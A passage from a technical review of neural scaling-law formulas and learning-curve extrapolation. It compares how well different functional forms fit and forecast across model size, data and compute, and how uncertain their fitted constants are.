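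Two fits of the same formula can also differ in error by as much as two competing formulas. The errors for M1 to M4 in the table come from correspondence between the two groups, and some differ from those in the original paper. M4's error on the translation task, for example, was 0.010 in the original paper but is 0.021 in the table.

### Choosing the number of breaks

With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so raw in-sample error is not a sound basis for choosing the number of breaks. Caballero and colleagues suggest holding out the largest few points in the fitting data and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts them. This keeps the runs used to score the final forecast out of the choice. The same back-test can be used to decide whether to drop small runs that lie before a sharp break.

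A back-test can detect only breaks that have already affected the data. The size of the effect depends on f. Suppose c₁ is 0.3 and the largest run is at a tenth of the scale of the break. If f is 1, the coming break has already lowered the loss there by 2.8%, which accurate measurements could detect. If f is 0.1, it has lowered the loss by about three parts in a trillion. With the same f, a run at half the scale of the break would show a reduction of only 0.003%.

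Caballero and colleagues found the same limit when they trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, averaging more than a thousand runs at each dataset size. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples. The broken law predicted results at larger sizes well only when the fitted data included sizes of at least 720. The largest size was 1,008, so the forecast distance was at most 1.4. In a simulation without noise, they still needed data up to about 415. They concluded that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

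They also show accurate forecasts at much longer distances, including some beyond 100,000 times. These individual curves show that the formula can work at long range, but not how often it would. For forecasts of more than ten times across the sizes of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, they selected tasks with little variation between runs and said that many others would need considerably more than the seven available points.

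The benchmark's results are now several years old, and its largest language model had about a billion parameters. Researchers have since fitted the M4 and broken-law formulas to grids of language models that vary in both size and training data, and Großmann and colleagues used broken laws in their 2026 materials study.

### What the learning-curve databases add

Research on smaller machine-learning methods offers many more curves and formulas. Its early results suggested that fit and extrapolation favour different formulas. In one study covered by Viering and Loog, an exponential curve with a floor had the lowest in-sample error on 64 of 86 datasets, and a power law with a floor had the lowest on 13. When Gu and colleagues scored extrapolation, the power law with a floor did best overall. But the two studies used different data, so the choice between fit and extrapolation may not explain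 why their results differ. Viering and Loog concluded that no single formula describes all learning curves.

In *LCDB 1.0*, Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023) made a direct comparison possible with their Learning Curve Database, which contains results for 20 classification methods on up to 246 datasets, with 25 splits of the data at each training size. They fitted 16 formulas to the first 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% of each curve and predicted the error at the largest size. The forecast distances, measured as the ratio of the largest size to the largest size used for fitting, are 20, 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25.

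The best formula in-sample was the Morgan-Mercer-Flodin curve, or MMF:

L(x) = (ab + c · x^d) / (b + x^d)

L falls from a at x = 0 towards c as x grows. Rearranging the formula gives (L − c)/(a − L) = b · x^(−d), which is M4 with α fixed at 1 and the guessing level fitted to the data. Two groups working on very different models arrived at nearly the same formula.

The table shows the positions of four of the 16 formulas, based on the average ranks that Mohr and colleagues report. The "inverse logarithm" is a constant plus a multiple of 1/log x. The "flat line" repeats the last observed error. The last column gives the rank correlation between the in-sample order and the extrapolation order of the 15 formulas other than the flat line. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relation.

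| Forecast distance | MMF | Power law plus floor | Inverse logarithm | Flat line | Rank correlation with fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample | 1 | 9 | 11 | 16 | – |
| 1.25 | 2 | 7 | 11 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0.68 |

The ranking changes gradually with distance. In-sample fit predicts the order of the formulas well at a distance of 1.25 and less well at 20. The inverse logarithm, which has only two constants, moves up from eleventh place to second. The flat line has the worst fit but gives the best forecasts at 1.25. Many curves have nearly levelled off there, and it has no slope to misestimate.

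The change matters less to a researcher who needs only one formula. MMF stays in the top three at every distance, and the formula that overtakes it from a distance of 2.5 onwards is closely related, a power law plus floor with a constant added to x. At a distance of 20, nine formulas have average ranks between 6.5 and 7.4, so their exact order matters little. On average, choosing by fit would have made extrapolation only slightly worse.

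The rows differ in the number of points available to fit as well as in forecast distance. With 10,000 training examples, the standard training sizes provide ten points below the 5% mark and 18 below the 80% mark. Formulas with fewer constants may therefore do better at long distances because the fits are less reliable, rather than because their shape is closer to the truth. The in-sample ranks pool all the fits, so they do not show how well in-sample error at 5% predicts how well a formula forecasts from 5%.

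*Comparing Learning Curve Extrapolation Methods in different Contexts* (Kielhöfer, 2024) separately varied where the fitted data ended and the target size. It compared the MMF formula, a flat line, and a matching method that averages the target-size results of other datasets with similar early curves, without fitting a formula. For most target sizes, the matching method did best when the fitted data ended below roughly a fifth or a tenth of the target. This cutoff moved with the target, which suggests that the ratio of the largest fitted size to the target size matters, as well as the number of points. MMF was the only fitted formula tested, so the results do not show where the ranking of formulas would change.

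The result also depended on what the forecast was for. On average, MMF predicted the error at the target size more accurately than the flat line did. But for deciding which of two methods would be better at that size, picking the one currently ahead worked better than comparing their MMF forecasts, no matter how little of the curve was known. Extrapolating both curves adds estimation error to each, which can reverse a correct ranking.

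*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025), the successor to the database, casts doubt on the assumption that learning curves improve smoothly and steadily. Yan and colleagues measured training sizes four times as densely and found that about 14% of curves get significantly worse at some point or fail to show steadily diminishing returns. Mohr and colleagues had compared only neighbouring sizes and concluded that the large majority of curves were well behaved. The typical squared error of a fitted power law was more than ten times as large on curves that got worse at some point. This test measured error only on the fitted points, so it does not update the earlier ranking by extrapolation. The problem was concentrated in certain methods, affecting 58% of curves for one type of support vector machine but only 3% for random forests.

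### A crossover in the wrong place

Developers also extrapolate to choose between two ways of training a model, which requires predicting where the two scaling curves cross. Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, tested this with language models by comparing a tuned baseline with a recipe that changed the activation function, increased weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) fourfold and rescaled the gradients before each update. The modified recipe performed better in small runs.

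Xiao fitted a power law plus a floor to five runs of each recipe, up to 40 exaflops (4×10¹⁹ FLOPs), and then trained larger models. The modified recipe departed from its predicted curve at about 300 exaflops, a forecast distance of less than 10, and the baseline did so at about 1,000 exaflops, a distance of less than 30. The fits implied that the baseline would overtake the modified recipe between 4,000 and 5,000 exaflops. It did so between 200 and 300, so the prediction was 13 to 25 times too high.

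A crossover is especially hard to predict because it depends on the small difference between two similar curves. If the curves approach each other by 0.01 nats with every tenfold increase in compute, an error of 0.01 nats in the predicted gap moves the crossing point by a factor of ten in compute. Xiao did not find the cause of the change but suggested that the learning rate might need a different adjustment at large scale. If so, a setting that worked for the small runs stopped working for larger ones, and the small-run data might have contained no evidence of this, whatever formula was fitted to it.

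Xiao tested only one functional form, so the experiment doesn't show whether another would have done better. A law with even one break has six constants, more than five runs can determine. Holding out runs at twice the fitted compute, as in the 2022 benchmark, probably wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because both recipes were still close to their predicted curves at 80 exaflops. Long extrapolations can succeed. Xiao notes that OpenAI reported accurate ones for GPT-4 over factors of 1,000 and 10,000, though the conditions that made them possible are unclear. More recent checks are often much shorter. Wang and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of 3, a distance at which both of Xiao's fits still held.

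## Language-model grids of model size and data

The comparisons so far varied one quantity at a time. Language-model developers choose model size and the amount of training data separately, so they need a formula that fits runs across a grid of the two. They may extrapolate to larger models, more data or both. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Christopher Bryant and Hao Liu fitted six functional forms to nine such grids. They scored every fit in-sample, by random cross-validation, and on held-out runs with the most compute or the most data.

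The six forms are the Chinchilla form, M4, the broken law and three newer ones. M4 and the broken law are at a disadvantage on a grid because here they reduce all the inputs to a single number.

### Forms for repeated data and for interactions

The Chinchilla form assumes that a model sees each training token once. When text is scarce, developers make several passes, or epochs, over the same data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues adapted the form to this case in 2023 by giving repeated tokens less weight than new ones. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain the steps. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of epochs after the first, the effective amount of data is

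D′ = U · [1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

The fitted constant R* sets how quickly repeated data loses its value. If R* is 10, three extra epochs are worth 2.6 epochs of new data, and no number of extra epochs is worth more than 10 such epochs.

A similar formula replaces the model size N with a smaller effective size N′ when the model is larger than the Chinchilla form's optimal size for U tokens. The predicted loss is E + A/N′^α + B/D′^β, with seven constants in all. Because N′ depends on U, model size and data interact even in a single epoch. But the predicted loss can never rise with more epochs, so under this formula repetition can be useless but not harmful.

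Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, proposed a form they call Farseer. For any one model size it is a power law in D plus a floor, but the floor, the coefficient and the exponent all change with N:

L(N, D) = e^(a₃·N^γ + b₃) + e^(a₂·N^β + b₂) · D^(−e^(a₁·N^α + b₁))

This form, which has nine constants, is the flexible formula that Luo and colleagues fitted to their models of computer code. With their constants, a model with one billion parameters and unlimited data would reach a loss of 0.227 under the Farseer form and 0.242 under the Chinchilla form. With 100 billion parameters, the losses would be 0.060 and 0.222.

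Li and colleagues chose the parts of their formula by in-sample fit. They estimated a coefficient and an exponent separately for each model size N, tried several simple ways of relating these to N, and kept the combination with the smallest squared residuals.

The form that Bryant and Liu proposed has eight fitted constants:

L(N, D, T) = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ

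Here D is the number of unique examples and T is the number of examples seen, including repeats. As in M4, L₀ is the loss from random guessing, which is ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats, for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The three terms of h describe a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. We call this formula the "saturating form" because the loss levels off at L₀ when h is large.

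Rearranging gives (L − E)/(L₀ − L) = h, which is M4 with α fixed at 1 and a sum of three terms in place of one power law. When h is small and no data repeat, the form is close to Chinchilla's. For example, with E = 1.8 and h = 0.05, dividing by 1 + h lowers the predicted loss by only 0.02 nats. The third term grows with N, so on a fixed set of data, adding parameters beyond a certain model size raises the loss, however long the model trains. The Chinchilla, Muennighoff and Farseer forms cannot represent this increase.

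### Nine grids and four scores

Bryant and Liu trained the models for four of the grids. Two contain image classifiers, one for the handwritten digits of MNIST and the other for the small photographs of CIFAR-100. The third, Darcy, contains networks that predict the pressure of a fluid flowing through porous material. The fourth contains small language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. Some of these runs repeat their data thousands of times.

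The other five grids come from published studies of language models. After duplicate runs are averaged, they contain 245 points (Chinchilla), 232 (Muennighoff), 35 (Gadre), 238 (Porian) and 400 (Farseer). Of these, only the Muennighoff grid includes runs that repeat training data.

Each holdout removes roughly the top 10% of runs by compute or by unique data. On the four new grids, the high-data holdout consists of the runs at the largest dataset size. That size is 1.9 times the next largest for MNIST, 2 times for CIFAR-100, 2.8 times for Darcy and 5 times for TinyStories, so the forecasts extrapolate only a short distance.

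The table gives root-mean-square errors in log loss, so 0.01 means an error of about 1% in the loss. Each cell names the best of the five earlier forms and gives its error, followed after a slash by the error of the saturating form. The cross-validation figures are averages over five random splits. The other figures are medians over 200 fits to resampled data.

| Grid | In-sample | Cross-validation | High compute | High data |
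|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Muennighoff 0.202 / 0.130 | Muennighoff 0.202 / 0.130 | M4 0.295 / 0.127 | Chinchilla 0.124 / 0.137 |
| CIFAR-100 | Muennighoff 0.064 / 0.062 | Muennighoff 0.089 / 0.062 | Muennighoff 0.091 / 0.083 | Muennighoff 0.121 / 0.078 |
| Darcy | Muennighoff 0.130 / 0.117 | Muennighoff 0.125 / 0.118 | Muennighoff 0.195 / 0.169 | Muennighoff 0.209 / 0.171 |
| TinyStories | Muennighoff 0.085 / 0.076 | Muennighoff 0.084 / 0.076 | Muennighoff 0.079 / 0.183 | Farseer 0.062 / 0.056 |
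| Chinchilla | Muennighoff and Farseer 0.015 / 0.014 | Muennighoff 0.014 / 0.028 | Farseer 0.015 / 0.008 | Farseer 0.013 / 0.008 |
| Muennighoff | Muennighoff 0.181 / 0.128 | Muennighoff 0.180 / 0.130 | Muennighoff 0.083 / 0.060 | Muennighoff 0.069 / 0.046 |
| Gadre | Farseer 0.019 / 0.015 | Farseer 0.021 / 0.024 | Muennighoff 0.024 / 0.014 | Muennighoff 0.024 / 0.014 |
| Porian | Farseer 0.055 / 0.047 | Muennighoff and Farseer 0.057 / 0.047 | Muennighoff 0.083 / 0.063 | M4 0.081 / 0.033 |
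| Farseer | Farseer 0.004 / 0.003 | Farseer 0.003 / 0.003 | Farseer 0.007 / 0.005 | Farseer 0.007 / 0.007 |

### Choosing among the earlier forms

Among the earlier forms, the one that fits best in-sample also extrapolates best in 11 of the 18 holdouts, if the tie on the Chinchilla grid counts as a match. At high compute, the best-fitting form differs from the one that extrapolates best on MNIST, Gadre and Porian.

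On MNIST, the Muennighoff form fits better than M4 (0.202 against 0.224) but predicts the high-compute runs worse (0.335 against 0.295), and the ranges of the two errors across resamples do not overlap. With errors of around 30%, neither form would be much use for forecasting.

The other two reversals are much less certain. On the Porian grid, the Farseer form does worse than the Muennighoff form, at 0.084 versus 0.083. On the Gadre grid the gap is wider, at 0.037 versus 0.024, but each holdout contains only four runs, and the high-compute and high-data results are identical. The ranges overlap on both grids.

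Penalizing extra constants would probably remove the disagreement on Gadre. The Farseer form has two more constants than the Muennighoff form, which adds 4 points to its AIC. With 35 runs, an in-sample error of 0.019 instead of 0.020 subtracts only about 3.6 points. On the Porian grid the better fit subtracts about 17 points, so the Farseer form would still have the lower AIC.

The formulas change rank more when the high-data runs are held out. On the Porian grid, M4 has nearly twice the in-sample error of the Farseer form (0.099 against 0.055) but a lower error on the held-out runs (0.081 against 0.101). The ranges overlap here too, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

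The Farseer form does even worse in-sample on TinyStories, where its error is 0.261, three times that of the Muennighoff form. Yet it has the lowest high-data error of the earlier forms, at 0.062 against 0.063 for both the Chinchilla and Muennighoff forms. This is probably because the Farseer form does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones. Some runs in the grid repeat 10,000 tokens up to 5,000 times, which a formula without that distinction cannot describe. The held-out runs have 500 million unique tokens and make at most five passes over them, so the distinction hardly matters there. The in-sample score mostly measured errors on runs with heavy repetition, which the holdout did not contain.

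Larger runs can be easier to predict than the runs used for fitting. On the Muennighoff grid, which includes runs of up to 9,000 epochs, every formula compared has a lower error on the held-out runs than on the runs it was fitted to. A ranking by average fit therefore depends on how many extreme runs the grid includes, as the theory of best approximating constants would suggest.

### Adding the saturating form

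When the saturating form is a candidate, choosing by raw fit selects it on all nine grids, because it has the lowest in-sample error on each. It also has the lowest error in 16 of the 18 holdouts. On the Farseer grid's high-data runs, its error equals the Farseer form's to three decimals but is lower in 72% of the resamples.

The first of the two exceptions is the high-data runs on MNIST, where the saturating form has an error of 0.137, about 10% above the Chinchilla form's. The second is larger. For the high-compute runs on TinyStories, the saturating form's error is 0.183, more than twice the Muennighoff form's 0.079. The ranges of the two TinyStories errors overlap, but a paired comparison is more informative. When Bryant and Liu fitted both forms to the same resampled runs, the Muennighoff form predicted better 94% of the time.

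They also tested a version of their form without the ceiling L₀. On TinyStories, removing the ceiling raises the in-sample error only from 0.076 to 0.077 but lowers the high-compute error from 0.183 to 0.123. On MNIST, it lowers the in-sample error from 0.130 to 0.128 and the high-data error from 0.137 to 0.097. The two versions fit almost equally well on both datasets, so comparing their in-sample errors would not show that the version without the ceiling extrapolates substantially better.

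The ceiling is still useful elsewhere. Removing it on CIFAR-100 nearly doubles the in-sample error, from 0.062 to 0.114, and raises the high-compute error from 0.083 to 0.153, so choosing by fit is correct there. On Darcy, choosing by fit is a mistake, because the version with the ceiling fits better (0.117 against 0.128) but has a higher median error at high compute (0.169 against 0.148).

Random cross-validation is not always a better guide than in-sample fit. On the Chinchilla grid it ranks the saturating form behind the Muennighoff, Farseer and Chinchilla forms, although the saturating form has by far the lowest error on both holdouts. The saturating form's average cross-validation error of 0.028 comes largely from one of five splits, which has an error of 0.090, while the other four average about 0.0125. In a grid without repeated data, T equals D, so the second and third terms of h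 both describe the effect of more data, and the fit can trade one off against the other. The term meant for overfitting supplies 64% of h at the centre of this grid, where it acts as a second power law in the amount of data. This flexibility probably makes the fit unstable when a random split removes certain runs.

### A partial three-stage test

The Farseer grid comes closest to using separate runs to fit the formulas, choose among them and score them. Ranked from lowest to highest in-sample error, the formulas are the saturating form (0.003), Farseer (0.004), Muennighoff (0.007), Chinchilla (0.009), and then M4 and the broken law (both 0.060). The order is the same at high compute, with errors of 0.005, 0.007, 0.017, 0.022 and 0.104.

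Bryant and Liu then refitted the forms to all 400 points and predicted seven further runs, which used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as the largest run in the grid. The saturating and Farseer forms predicted these runs about equally well, and both were much more accurate than the Chinchilla form. In the original test by Li and colleagues, the average error was 0.50% for the Farseer form and 2.68% for Chinchilla. The largest test model had 25.1 billion parameters, 3.9 times as many as the largest model in the grid, and the Farseer form's prediction of its loss was off by 0.47%.

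Both criteria would have picked the same form, so this result can't show which is better.

Li and colleagues also varied the forecast distance for their own formula, predicting the loss of models with 6.4 billion parameters from smaller ones. The error was 0.60% when the fit included models of up to 1.9 billion parameters and 0.06% when it included models of up to 5.4 billion. The second fit also had more points, so the shorter distance accounts for only part of the improvement.

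### The Skaling form

The Chinchilla form's main fault, as Videau and colleagues showed, is that it treats model size and data as independent. Their remedy adds one constant, k:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

The Skaling form with k = 1 is the Chinchilla form. When k is below 1, extra data help a large model more than a small one. For example, if k is 0.4 and the data term is 0.5, halving the data term lowers the loss by 0.11 when the size term is 0.5, and by 0.16 when the size term is 0.1, as it would be for a larger model. Under the Chinchilla form, the loss would fall by 0.25 in both cases. The fitted k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on the Farseer grid and on a new grid trained for the study. It was between 0.77 and 0.90 on a grid of code models and on the original Chinchilla runs, and the Skaling form predicted about as well as the Chinchilla form there.

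The new grid gives a forecast distance of at least ten. Its three most distant test runs used about 10²² FLOPs, roughly ten times as many as any run in the grid. The table gives average percentage errors.

| Form | Random held-out runs | Larger models | More data | Most distant runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| Farseer | 1.66 | 0.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Skaling | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

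The Skaling form is best throughout, but the ranking of the other two depends on which runs are held out. The Chinchilla form has about half the Farseer form's error on random held-out runs but a larger error on the most distant ones. A developer using cross-validation to choose between those two would pick the one that is worse for the long forecast. Three runs are too few to be sure of this, and the Farseer form's error varied considerably between fits.

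A form with the wrong shape is much more sensitive to which runs it is fitted to. Videau and colleagues repeated the fits using only low-compute runs along two edges of the grid: small models trained on varying amounts of data, and models of varying sizes trained on little data. The Chinchilla form's error on the most distant runs rose from 5.17% to 14.63%, while the Skaling form's rose from 0.70% to 1.15%.

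Their test on expensive runs used the Farseer grid. They grouped runs by the ratio of training tokens to parameters, held out the eight most expensive runs at each of 14 ratios, and fitted each form once to the remaining cheap runs. As a further comparison, they fitted a separate power law in compute, with a floor, at each ratio. These are the average percentage errors on the 112 held-out runs:

| Form | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All |
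|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Farseer | 0.46 | 1.20 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Skaling | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate power laws | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

Overall, the Chinchilla form's error is 3.9 times the Skaling form's. The Chinchilla form is least accurate in the middle column, which covers the ratios that make the best use of compute. When it was fitted to the whole grid, its errors were smallest in the middle and largest at the corners, so a map of the in-sample errors would not have shown where the extrapolation would fail. At the ratios in the middle column, the separate power laws are slightly better than the Skaling form. A developer who always trains at one of these ratios may need only a one-variable formula, though it can't help with choosing the ratio.

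### When the fitting method changes the ranking

The two studies report similar errors for the Chinchilla form on the Farseer grid, but their errors for the Farseer form differ by a factor of about six. In cross-validation by Bryant and Liu, the error was about 0.3% for the Farseer form and 0.9% for the Chinchilla form. In the random held-out test by Videau and colleagues, it was 1.73% for the Farseer form and 0.77% for the Chinchilla form.

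The difference probably comes from the search for constants. The Farseer form has exponents inside exponents, so an optimiser can easily stop at a poor solution. Bryant and Liu started the search from 200 random points for this form and 30 for the others. Videau and colleagues tried several optimisers, including the original paper's procedure, without getting a much better fit.

On the seven large Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues report average errors of 2.31% for the Skaling form and 2.43% for the Farseer form, compared with 0.50% in the original Farseer study. They fitted only 302 runs and left out the largest models, so they had to extrapolate further and the figures are not directly comparable. A poor search for a formula's parameters can also make the formula look bad on every criterion at once, and a low in-sample error is at least evidence that the search worked. The studies that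 proposed the Skaling and saturating forms did not test each other's formulas, so the choice between the two remains open.

### The unified form

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends the broken law to several inputs. For model size and data, its basic part with one break is

K(N, D) = b · N^(−c₁) · D^(−c₂) · [1 + (N^p · D^q/d)^(1/f)]^(−f)

The exponents of both inputs change where N^p · D^q reaches d, so the break occurs at a different amount of data for each model size. The full form adds similar parts for each input that may limit performance, along with a floor and a separate term for overfitting. It can also cap any part R at a by replacing R with 1/(1/R + 1/a), which is close to R when R is small and never exceeds a. The expression h/(1 + h) in the saturating form is the same formula with R = h and a = 1.

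The unified form extrapolated best on eight of nine language-model tasks. On the Chinchilla runs its error in log loss was 0.004, against 0.017 for the Chinchilla form. On the Muennighoff runs it was 0.008, against 0.062 for the Muennighoff form. Bryant and Liu split the data differently, so these figures do not show whether the unified form is better than the saturating one.

Most of the formulas it was compared with were simplified versions of it. With enough breaks, each of these can approximate any smooth surface as closely as the full form can, so the differences in extrapolation come from which surfaces each version can describe with few constants.

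*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* recommends choosing the number of breaks with the back-test that Caballero and colleagues suggested for the broken law, and also uses it to set the strength of a penalty on the exponents. Fitting, choosing and scoring are done on separate runs. But the paper does not report what AIC or BIC would have chosen, so the results do not show how much the back-test improves on them.

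### Testing the advice instead of the prediction

Developers often use a grid formula to choose a configuration rather than to predict a loss. Lovelace and colleagues tested their formula in both ways. They keep the Chinchilla form with all tokens counted as new and add a penalty for repetition:

P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

R is again the number of epochs after the first. The penalty is larger for more epochs, larger models and less unique data, so extra epochs can raise the loss. Their formula fitted both their own runs and the Muennighoff runs better than the Muennighoff form did. The comparison on the Muennighoff runs is a fairer test than most because they had not used those runs while developing the formula.

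They then trained the configuration that each formula predicted to be best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2×10¹⁹ FLOPs, the Chinchilla form gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, which resulted in a loss of 3.02 nats. The Muennighoff form gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, with a loss of 2.96 nats, and the new formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, with a loss of 2.88 nats. The formulas that fit better led to lower losses, and the order was the same in two tests with less compute, although at 10¹⁹ FLOPs the highest and lowest losses differed by only about 0.03 nats.

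The advice did not hold up at larger budgets. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Ethan Baron and colleagues found that for 100 million unique tokens, the formula's predicted loss is lowest at a budget between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Beyond that, more compute must go into a larger model or more epochs, and either raises the penalty. Lovelace and colleagues tested only budgets in the range where the predicted loss still falls.

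When Baron and colleagues followed the same approach with their own models, the measured loss did eventually rise. They attribute part of the problem to keeping weight decay and other training settings fixed at every scale. With tuned settings and ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models, they reached a loss below 3.20 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs, compared with a best of 3.35 under the earlier approach. A formula can fit its runs well and still be a poor guide to larger runs if the settings used do not suit them.

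Their results also suggest that testing a formula only a short way beyond the fitted compute can overstate how well it extrapolates. Their formula accurately predicted the three check runs at up to twice the fitted compute. But when they trained recommended configurations at up to 12 times that compute, the losses of single models with tuned settings drifted from the predictions. They suggest this is probably because the recommended models were much larger than any in the fit, or repeated the data many more times.

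Their formula beat two earlier forms, one of them the saturating form extended to cover ensembles, in both cross-validation and extrapolation. The two criteria agree again, but the best formula is different from the one in *Practical Scaling Laws*.

### Home advantage and short distances

In all six studies that propose a formula, the proposed formula has the best overall record. Researchers know their own formula best, can tune its fitting procedure, and are more likely to publish it if it does well. A formula that fitted closely but extrapolated badly might never be published, which may partly explain why fit and extrapolation often agree.

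Most forecast distances that can be calculated from these studies are also below ten. The largest test run on the Farseer grid used about 2×10²² FLOPs. Li and colleagues say that training a leading language model often takes more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, over 400 times as much.

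## How far the data settle the prediction within one formula

Comparisons between formulas usually give each formula a single set of constants. If many sets fit about equally well, the choice of constants can affect the prediction as much as the choice of formula. In the opening case, any floor from 1.2 to 1.8 nats fitted the five budgets of Wang and colleagues nearly as well as 1.5 did. If the other two constants are chosen to match the fitted curve over those budgets, the formula predicts a loss at 10²² FLOPs of about 1.90 nats with a floor of 1.2 and 2.03 with a floor of 1.8. This range of about 0.14 nats within one formula is nearly as large as the 0.16-nat gap between the original predictions with and without a floor.

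### Fits that are almost equally good

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei measured how far apart such predictions can be. They first designed an ambiguous artificial case, in which the true curve is a power law whose exponent drops from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7×10¹⁸ FLOPs. They drew ten losses from this curve between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, added 2% noise, and fitted a power law plus a floor. Two of the resulting fits had fitting losses within 0.12% of each other, but at 300 times the largest fitted compute, they differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

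All fits within 1% of the best one predict a loss between 0.12 and 0.24 at that distance. The true curve, continued with its published constants, has a loss of 0.045 there. In the fits, a floor takes the place of the change in exponent and then keeps the predictions too high. The constants are very uncertain in this example, but using the wrong form harms the prediction even more.

Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published collections of 81 to 149 language-model runs each. They fitted the Chinchilla form by the standard method, starting the optimiser from 3,125 combinations of constants. They then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well and gave the highest or lowest prediction at 300 times the largest compute, with 20 tokens per parameter. Depending on the collection, the highest and lowest predictions differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach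 a target loss.

This search was local, so the true ranges could be wider. But the standard fits also had fitting losses 2% to 180% above the minimum. If they had been better, fewer other sets of constants would have fit the data as well, so some of the range comes from a poor search for the constants and would remain even with perfect data.

These near-ties also affect comparisons between formulas. A held-out test evaluates each formula only with the constants the optimiser returned, and other constants that fit almost as well might have changed the ranking. For the image model with exponents of −0.24 and −0.40, held-out runs separated two such fits.

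### What a certified search guarantees

An ordinary optimiser returns the best fit it has found, with no limit on how much better an undiscovered one could be. Mlodozeniec and Frei use a method called branch and bound, which does provide a limit. For one variable, they rewrite the power law plus floor as

L = E + c · r^s

Here s is the natural logarithm of the scale divided by the smallest scale in the data, c is the excess loss at that smallest scale, and r is e^(−α). Since s is never negative for the fitted runs, raising E, c or r can never lower a prediction. The search then works as follows:

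1. Choose a lowest and a highest value for each constant. Together these define a box of possible fits.
2. For each run, compute the lowest prediction in the box from the three lowest values and the highest prediction from the three highest.
3. If the measured loss lies outside this range, its distance from the range is an error that every fit in the box must make. Average the penalties for these errors to get a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
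4. Discard the box if its bound is no better than the best fit found so far. Otherwise keep it.
5. Split the remaining box with the lowest bound in half along its widest side, and repeat.
6. Stop when the best fit found is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest remaining bound.

For example, suppose a box has E between 1.0 and 1.2, c between 1.0 and 1.5, and r between 0.8 and 0.9. For a run with s = 2, the fits in the box predict losses from 1.64 to 2.42. If the measured loss is 2.60, every fit in the box predicts a loss at least 7% too low.

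A second search finds the range of predictions that near-optimal fits give at a target scale. To find the highest, it starts with the box that allows the highest prediction and discards boxes that cannot contain a near-optimal fit. It stops when the remaining box that allows the highest prediction contains only near-optimal fits. It finds the lowest prediction the same way, starting with the box that allows the lowest.

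The guarantee applies to one formula, one dataset, one fitting loss and the starting box. It does not cover other formulas, or the losses that the same runs would have had with another random seed. The worst-case amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of constants. For the three constants of the artificial case, certifying each end of the range took less than a minute. For the five constants of the Chinchilla form, certifying the range at the necessary tolerance required too much computation, so the factors of 14 to 146 are not certified. For the four published collections, the method certified only how far the standard fits were from the minimum.

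### How distance amplifies an error

The pure power law shows most simply why small differences in fit become large differences in prediction. Lourie and colleagues treat it as a straight-line regression of log loss on log scale. With K measured scales, the least-squares prediction is a weighted sum of the measured log losses. The weight on measurement j is

h_j = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

Here u_j is the log of scale j, ū is the average of these logs, u* is the log of the target scale, and S is the sum of (u_j − ū)² over all measurements. An error of ε in measurement j changes the predicted log loss by h_j · ε.

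Lourie and colleagues work out the weights for four evenly spaced scales and a target one step beyond them. If each step is a factor of ten, the formula gives these weights at longer distances:

| Measurement | Forecast distance 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Second | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Largest | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A 1% error in the largest run's loss changes the prediction by about 1% at a distance of 10 and 1.6% at 1,000. The smallest run has a negative weight, so if its measured loss is 2% too high, the prediction at 1,000 is about 2.2% too low.

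Errors of this kind are likely, because small models are unusually sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Lourie and colleagues saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Trying too few combinations always leaves the measured loss too high. If the excess is largest for the smallest models, the fitted curve is too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

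Estimating a floor greatly increases the amplification. Suppose the five budgets in the opening case are evenly spaced and the target is 100 times the largest. With a pure power law, an error of 0.01 nats at the largest budget changes the prediction by about 0.014 nats. With a free floor near 1.5, a linear approximation gives a change of about 0.07 nats, five times as much. The floor estimate depends on a slight bend over a factor of 17 in compute, and a small error can look like a change in that bend.

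Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness in real runs. They fitted scaling laws to separate samples of models with 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but the estimated floors varied widely.

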